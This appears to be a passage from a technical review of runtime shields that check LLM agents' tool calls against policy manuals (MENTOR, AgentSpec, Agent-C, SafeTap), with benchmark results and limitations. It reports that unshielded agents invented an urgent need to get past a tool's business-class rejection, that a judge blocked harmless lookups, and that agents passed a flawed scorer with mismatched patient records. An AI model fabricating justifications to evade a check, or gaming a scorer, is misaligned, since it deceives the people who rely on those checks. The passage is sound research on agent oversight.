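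On AgentOrca, a benchmark with 90 banking and healthcare tasks, Llama 3.1 succeeded on none of them without a shield. The prompt shield raised its score to 76 per cent in banking and 85 per cent in healthcare. The larger Qwen3.6 improved less, from 82 to 90 per cent in banking and from 87 to 92 per cent in healthcare.

The other main benchmark, MANTRA, has 191 tasks in four domains. Two commercial models improved in all four. GPT-5.4 mini went from 34 to 61 per cent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 per cent on retail. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nine points on airline tasks but went only from 23 to 26 per cent on retail, a gain well within the margin of error. The same four researchers wrote MANTRA and MENTOR, so the AgentOrca results are more independent evidence.

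The gains of the freely available models on MANTRA are harder to measure because Anand and colleagues report two different sets of unshielded scores. In Sneaky Sasquatch, a domain where the agent treats patients, Gemma 4 scored 23 per cent without the shield in one set and 42 in the other. It scored 79 per cent with the shield in the table that has the higher figure, so the improvement is large either way. On retail tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 21 or 39 per cent without a shield and about 40 with the prompt shield, so the shield either nearly doubled its score or made almost no difference. With the token shield, it scored only 18 per cent. The token shield mainly helped Llama 3.1, which did better with it than with the prompt shield in all four domains.

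A shield that makes an agent more consistent can also prevent it from ever completing some tasks. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs rose from 49 to 63 per cent, but the share it completed at least once fell from 95 to 86 per cent. Chance could explain a drop of this size, but so could a mistranslated rule, which would block the right solution in every run.

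The comparison also included three existing systems. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, Progent has a language model write and update the rules during the task, and DynaGuard uses a language model as a judge. MENTOR usually did better, but on a subset of the operations tasks, Qwen3.6 reached 77 per cent with AgentSpec and 70 per cent with MENTOR.

The other systems' main weakness was that they blocked calls without offering an alternative. In 20 runs of a business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking 13 times, and five runs ended with no flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because its judge required user confirmation where the manual did not. Agents also tried to evade the rule. When the booking tool rejected a business-class request with a message that an urgent need was required, unshielded agents often invented one.

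### Weaker translators and labellers

Anand and colleagues also had other models write the specification, and measured the share of tasks in which all three runs succeeded. With Qwen3 as the agent on the operations tasks, this share was 64 per cent with the specification by Claude Opus 5 and 68 per cent with the one by GPT-5.5, but only 34 per cent with those by Claude Sonnet and Qwen3.8. On retail tasks, the Sonnet specification did slightly better than the Opus one, 46 to 39 per cent, so a stronger model does not always write a better specification.

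The choice of labeller mattered even more when Qwen3 was treating patients. The score was 80 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, 70 per cent with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, and between 2 and 7 per cent with five freely available models that had no extra training. Without any shield, Qwen3 completed at least 33 per cent of these tasks in five runs out of five, which is a stricter test than succeeding in three out of three. The shield with a poor labeller was therefore much worse than no shield. On retail tasks, all the labellers gave scores between 35 and 44 per cent.

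Training can fix much of this. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4.1's labels from other domains, reached 68 per cent on the patient tasks. A company could run such a model on its own computers. GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task. Each manual needs to be translated only once, and Anand and colleagues did this with a subscription that cost 100 dollars a month.

### Earlier systems for checking actions

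Earlier systems automated parts of this process. The Safety Chip, published by Ziyi Yang and colleagues in 2023, was one of the first for robots controlled by language models. It translated safety rules from English into LTL, used an automaton to remove forbidden actions, and gave the language model an explanation of any violation so that it could plan again. ShieldAgent, published by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues in 2025, extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by the actions they concern. When an agent proposes an action, it retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them.

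*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for such rules, each of which has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the check), the software prompts the user to confirm (the response). Other responses are to stop, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

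The researchers wrote the first rules by hand. With these rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of its hazardous instructions, while its success rate on harmless ones fell only slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules and the Python code for the checks. For the household robot, they gave o1 examples of risky tasks and ten safety guidelines they had summarized from the dataset.

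Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent for o1's household rules. They also say the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of risky cases, but that share is normally the recall. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about three risky cases in ten.

Some rules missed dangers, and others blocked harmless actions. A rule about misplacing a lighted candle did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another rule missed the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. For the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

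In other tests, o1's rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky programs, but some of them protected only the files that appeared in the examples. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, while handwritten rules prevented all eight. o1's rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

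Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate agent instructions into policy code instead of designing a new language. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, is a natural target for such translations. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who is asking, what they want to do and which resource it concerns. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so a rule such as "scan before installing" works only if other software records the scan and passes that information to Cedar. Soteria also generates specifications, which people then inspect.

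### Checking the whole record

Many rules for agents depend on what happened earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a language for such rules. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Forall" restricts every call to a tool. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. The rule also checks that the customer's ID matches the order's owner, so that a customer can't log in and read somebody else's order.

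Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, the software adds it to the record and uses a solver to check that the rules still hold. If they don't, the model has to generate another call. Agent-C can discard just the faulty text and continue from there with freely available models, but it has to request a whole new answer from commercial ones. If the agent tries to end a session before making a required call, the session ends with an error.

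Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. It raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Developers normally write the rules, but Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate English policies into Agent-C's language.

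### Permitted steps into a dead end

Neither a check of the current action nor a complete record of the past is always enough. One of MENTOR's operations tasks involves installing software. The agent has to scan the program for vulnerabilities before installing it, and has to archive the scan report before it finishes. Suppose the manual also forbids archiving a report once the agent has closed the scanner, and closing is final. In LTL, the two requirements on archiving are

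- F archived
- G(closed → G ¬archived)

The agent scans the program, installs it and closes the scanner. No rule forbids any of these steps, so a local checker, which checks only for violations so far, approves all three. The agent must now archive the report before it can finish, but the rules forbid archiving it. The checker will correctly block every attempt to archive or finish, but the task can no longer be completed.

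Solving the game reveals the problem in advance. Whenever the scanner is closed and the report is not in the archive, every continuation breaks a rule. The software therefore marks closing the scanner as unsafe until the agent has archived the report. The same reasoning rules out driving the cart at speed 2 when it is three cells from the crossing.

The game can use only what the specification contains. If closing the scanner deletes the report, and the manual doesn't mention this, a shield built from the manual will let the agent close the scanner too early. MENTOR also appears to look ahead only for rules about order, because it checks arguments separately, one call at a time. If a trip has a spending limit, the agent could spend most of the money on a hotel and then be unable to afford the flight.

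### A robot that takes orders in English

Shields for robots account for the environment from the start. *SafeTap*, which Rodríguez and Sánchez presented in 2026 at a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning, uses a synthesized shield to control a simulated four-legged robot that receives orders in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an order such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turn and other details. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind and battery.

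The specification is in LTL modulo theories, the logic in which formulas can contain numerical comparisons, here applied to strings of bits. One rule is

G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping with a low battery. In the safety game, the ground may switch from flat to slippery at any moment. If an order would lead to a violation, the shield replaces it, and another copy of the language model explains the change to the user.

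The language models translate orders, explain corrections and can plan the robot's route, but they never receive the formal specification, which is an input to the process. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't state who wrote it, but no part of their system generates rules, so people presumably wrote it by hand.

The researchers simulated four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. When a person gave the orders, the robot committed 495 violations without the shield and none with it. When a language model did the planning, the robot committed 560 without the shield. Sending the explanations back to the planner reduced this to 356, and the shield again reduced it to zero. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step on average, and 20 milliseconds were available for each step.

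The table compares the four systems whose methods and tests this section describes in most detail.

| System | Input | Formal language | Who checks the specification | What enforcement considers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | procedural manual | LTL over finite traces, with separate argument constraints | language models, using test traces | unavoidable later violations of the rules about order | office, customer-service and healthcare tasks |
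| AgentSpec, with rules by o1 | guidelines, risk descriptions or traffic laws | trigger, check and response, with checks in Python | users are meant to review the rules | the current action or state, and earlier calls if a rule refers to them | risky code, a household robot and self-driving cars |
| Agent-C | rules written by developers | its own temporal language, converted to first-order logic | the developers | all calls so far and the proposed one | retail and airline tasks |
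| SafeTap | LTL formulas, presumably handwritten | LTL with comparisons of bit strings | presumably the researchers | unavoidable later violations | simulated four-legged robots |

The two systems with handwritten rules report perfect compliance, and the two with generated rules don't. The tests measure different things, so these results alone don't show that handwritten rules are better.

### Obeying the rules and preventing the harm

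An agent can score 100 per cent for obeying the formal rules and still do something the document was meant to prevent. Agent-C's refund rule is an example. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal condition requires that the payment method match the original or that its name contain "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the condition does not check whose gift card it is. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks this, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still score 100 per cent.

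SafeTap's count of zero violations has a similar limit. The shield blocks whatever violates the specification, and the researchers counted violations of that same specification, so a nonzero count would have indicated a software error. The rules are meant to keep the robot from falling or hitting something. In a test with odd orders such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 instability events over 160 runs without the shield, but reported no count with it. The shield lowered the robot's average speed level from about 11 to 7, which may well have made it more stable.

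The gap is easy to see in AgentSpec's generated rules because Wang and colleagues tested them on dangerous and harmless tasks instead of checking whether they were enforced as written. The ban on pouring works exactly as written and prevents spills on laptops, but it also stops the robot from doing its job.

MENTOR's scores come from the benchmarks' own checks, so a mistranslated rule can lower them, but those checks can also be wrong. Anand and colleagues found such a fault in a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, which they left out of their main results. In its hospital tasks, the agent has to look up a patient's insurance and other details, then use them to register the patient. The simulated registration tool returned the correct record whatever the agent entered, and the scoring program checked only the tool's output. As a result, 68 per cent of the "successful" runs by unshielded Qwen3 and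 48 per cent of those by unshielded Llama 3.1 contained a registration that did not match the lookups. None of the successful runs with the prompt shield had this fault, because one of the shield's rules compares the registration with the lookups. In a real hospital, the wrong entries could have reached the patient's file.

MENTOR also controls only an agent's tool calls, not what the agent writes to people, so an agent that isn't allowed to issue a refund could still promise one to a customer.

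An agent may follow a manual perfectly and still not achieve the manual's purpose. For example, a company restricts business class in its travel manual mainly to save money. If the only economy seat left costs more than a business seat, an agent that obeys the rule books the more expensive ticket. A compliance test counts this as a success, and the company would notice the problem only by comparing its travel costs before and after it introduced the shield.
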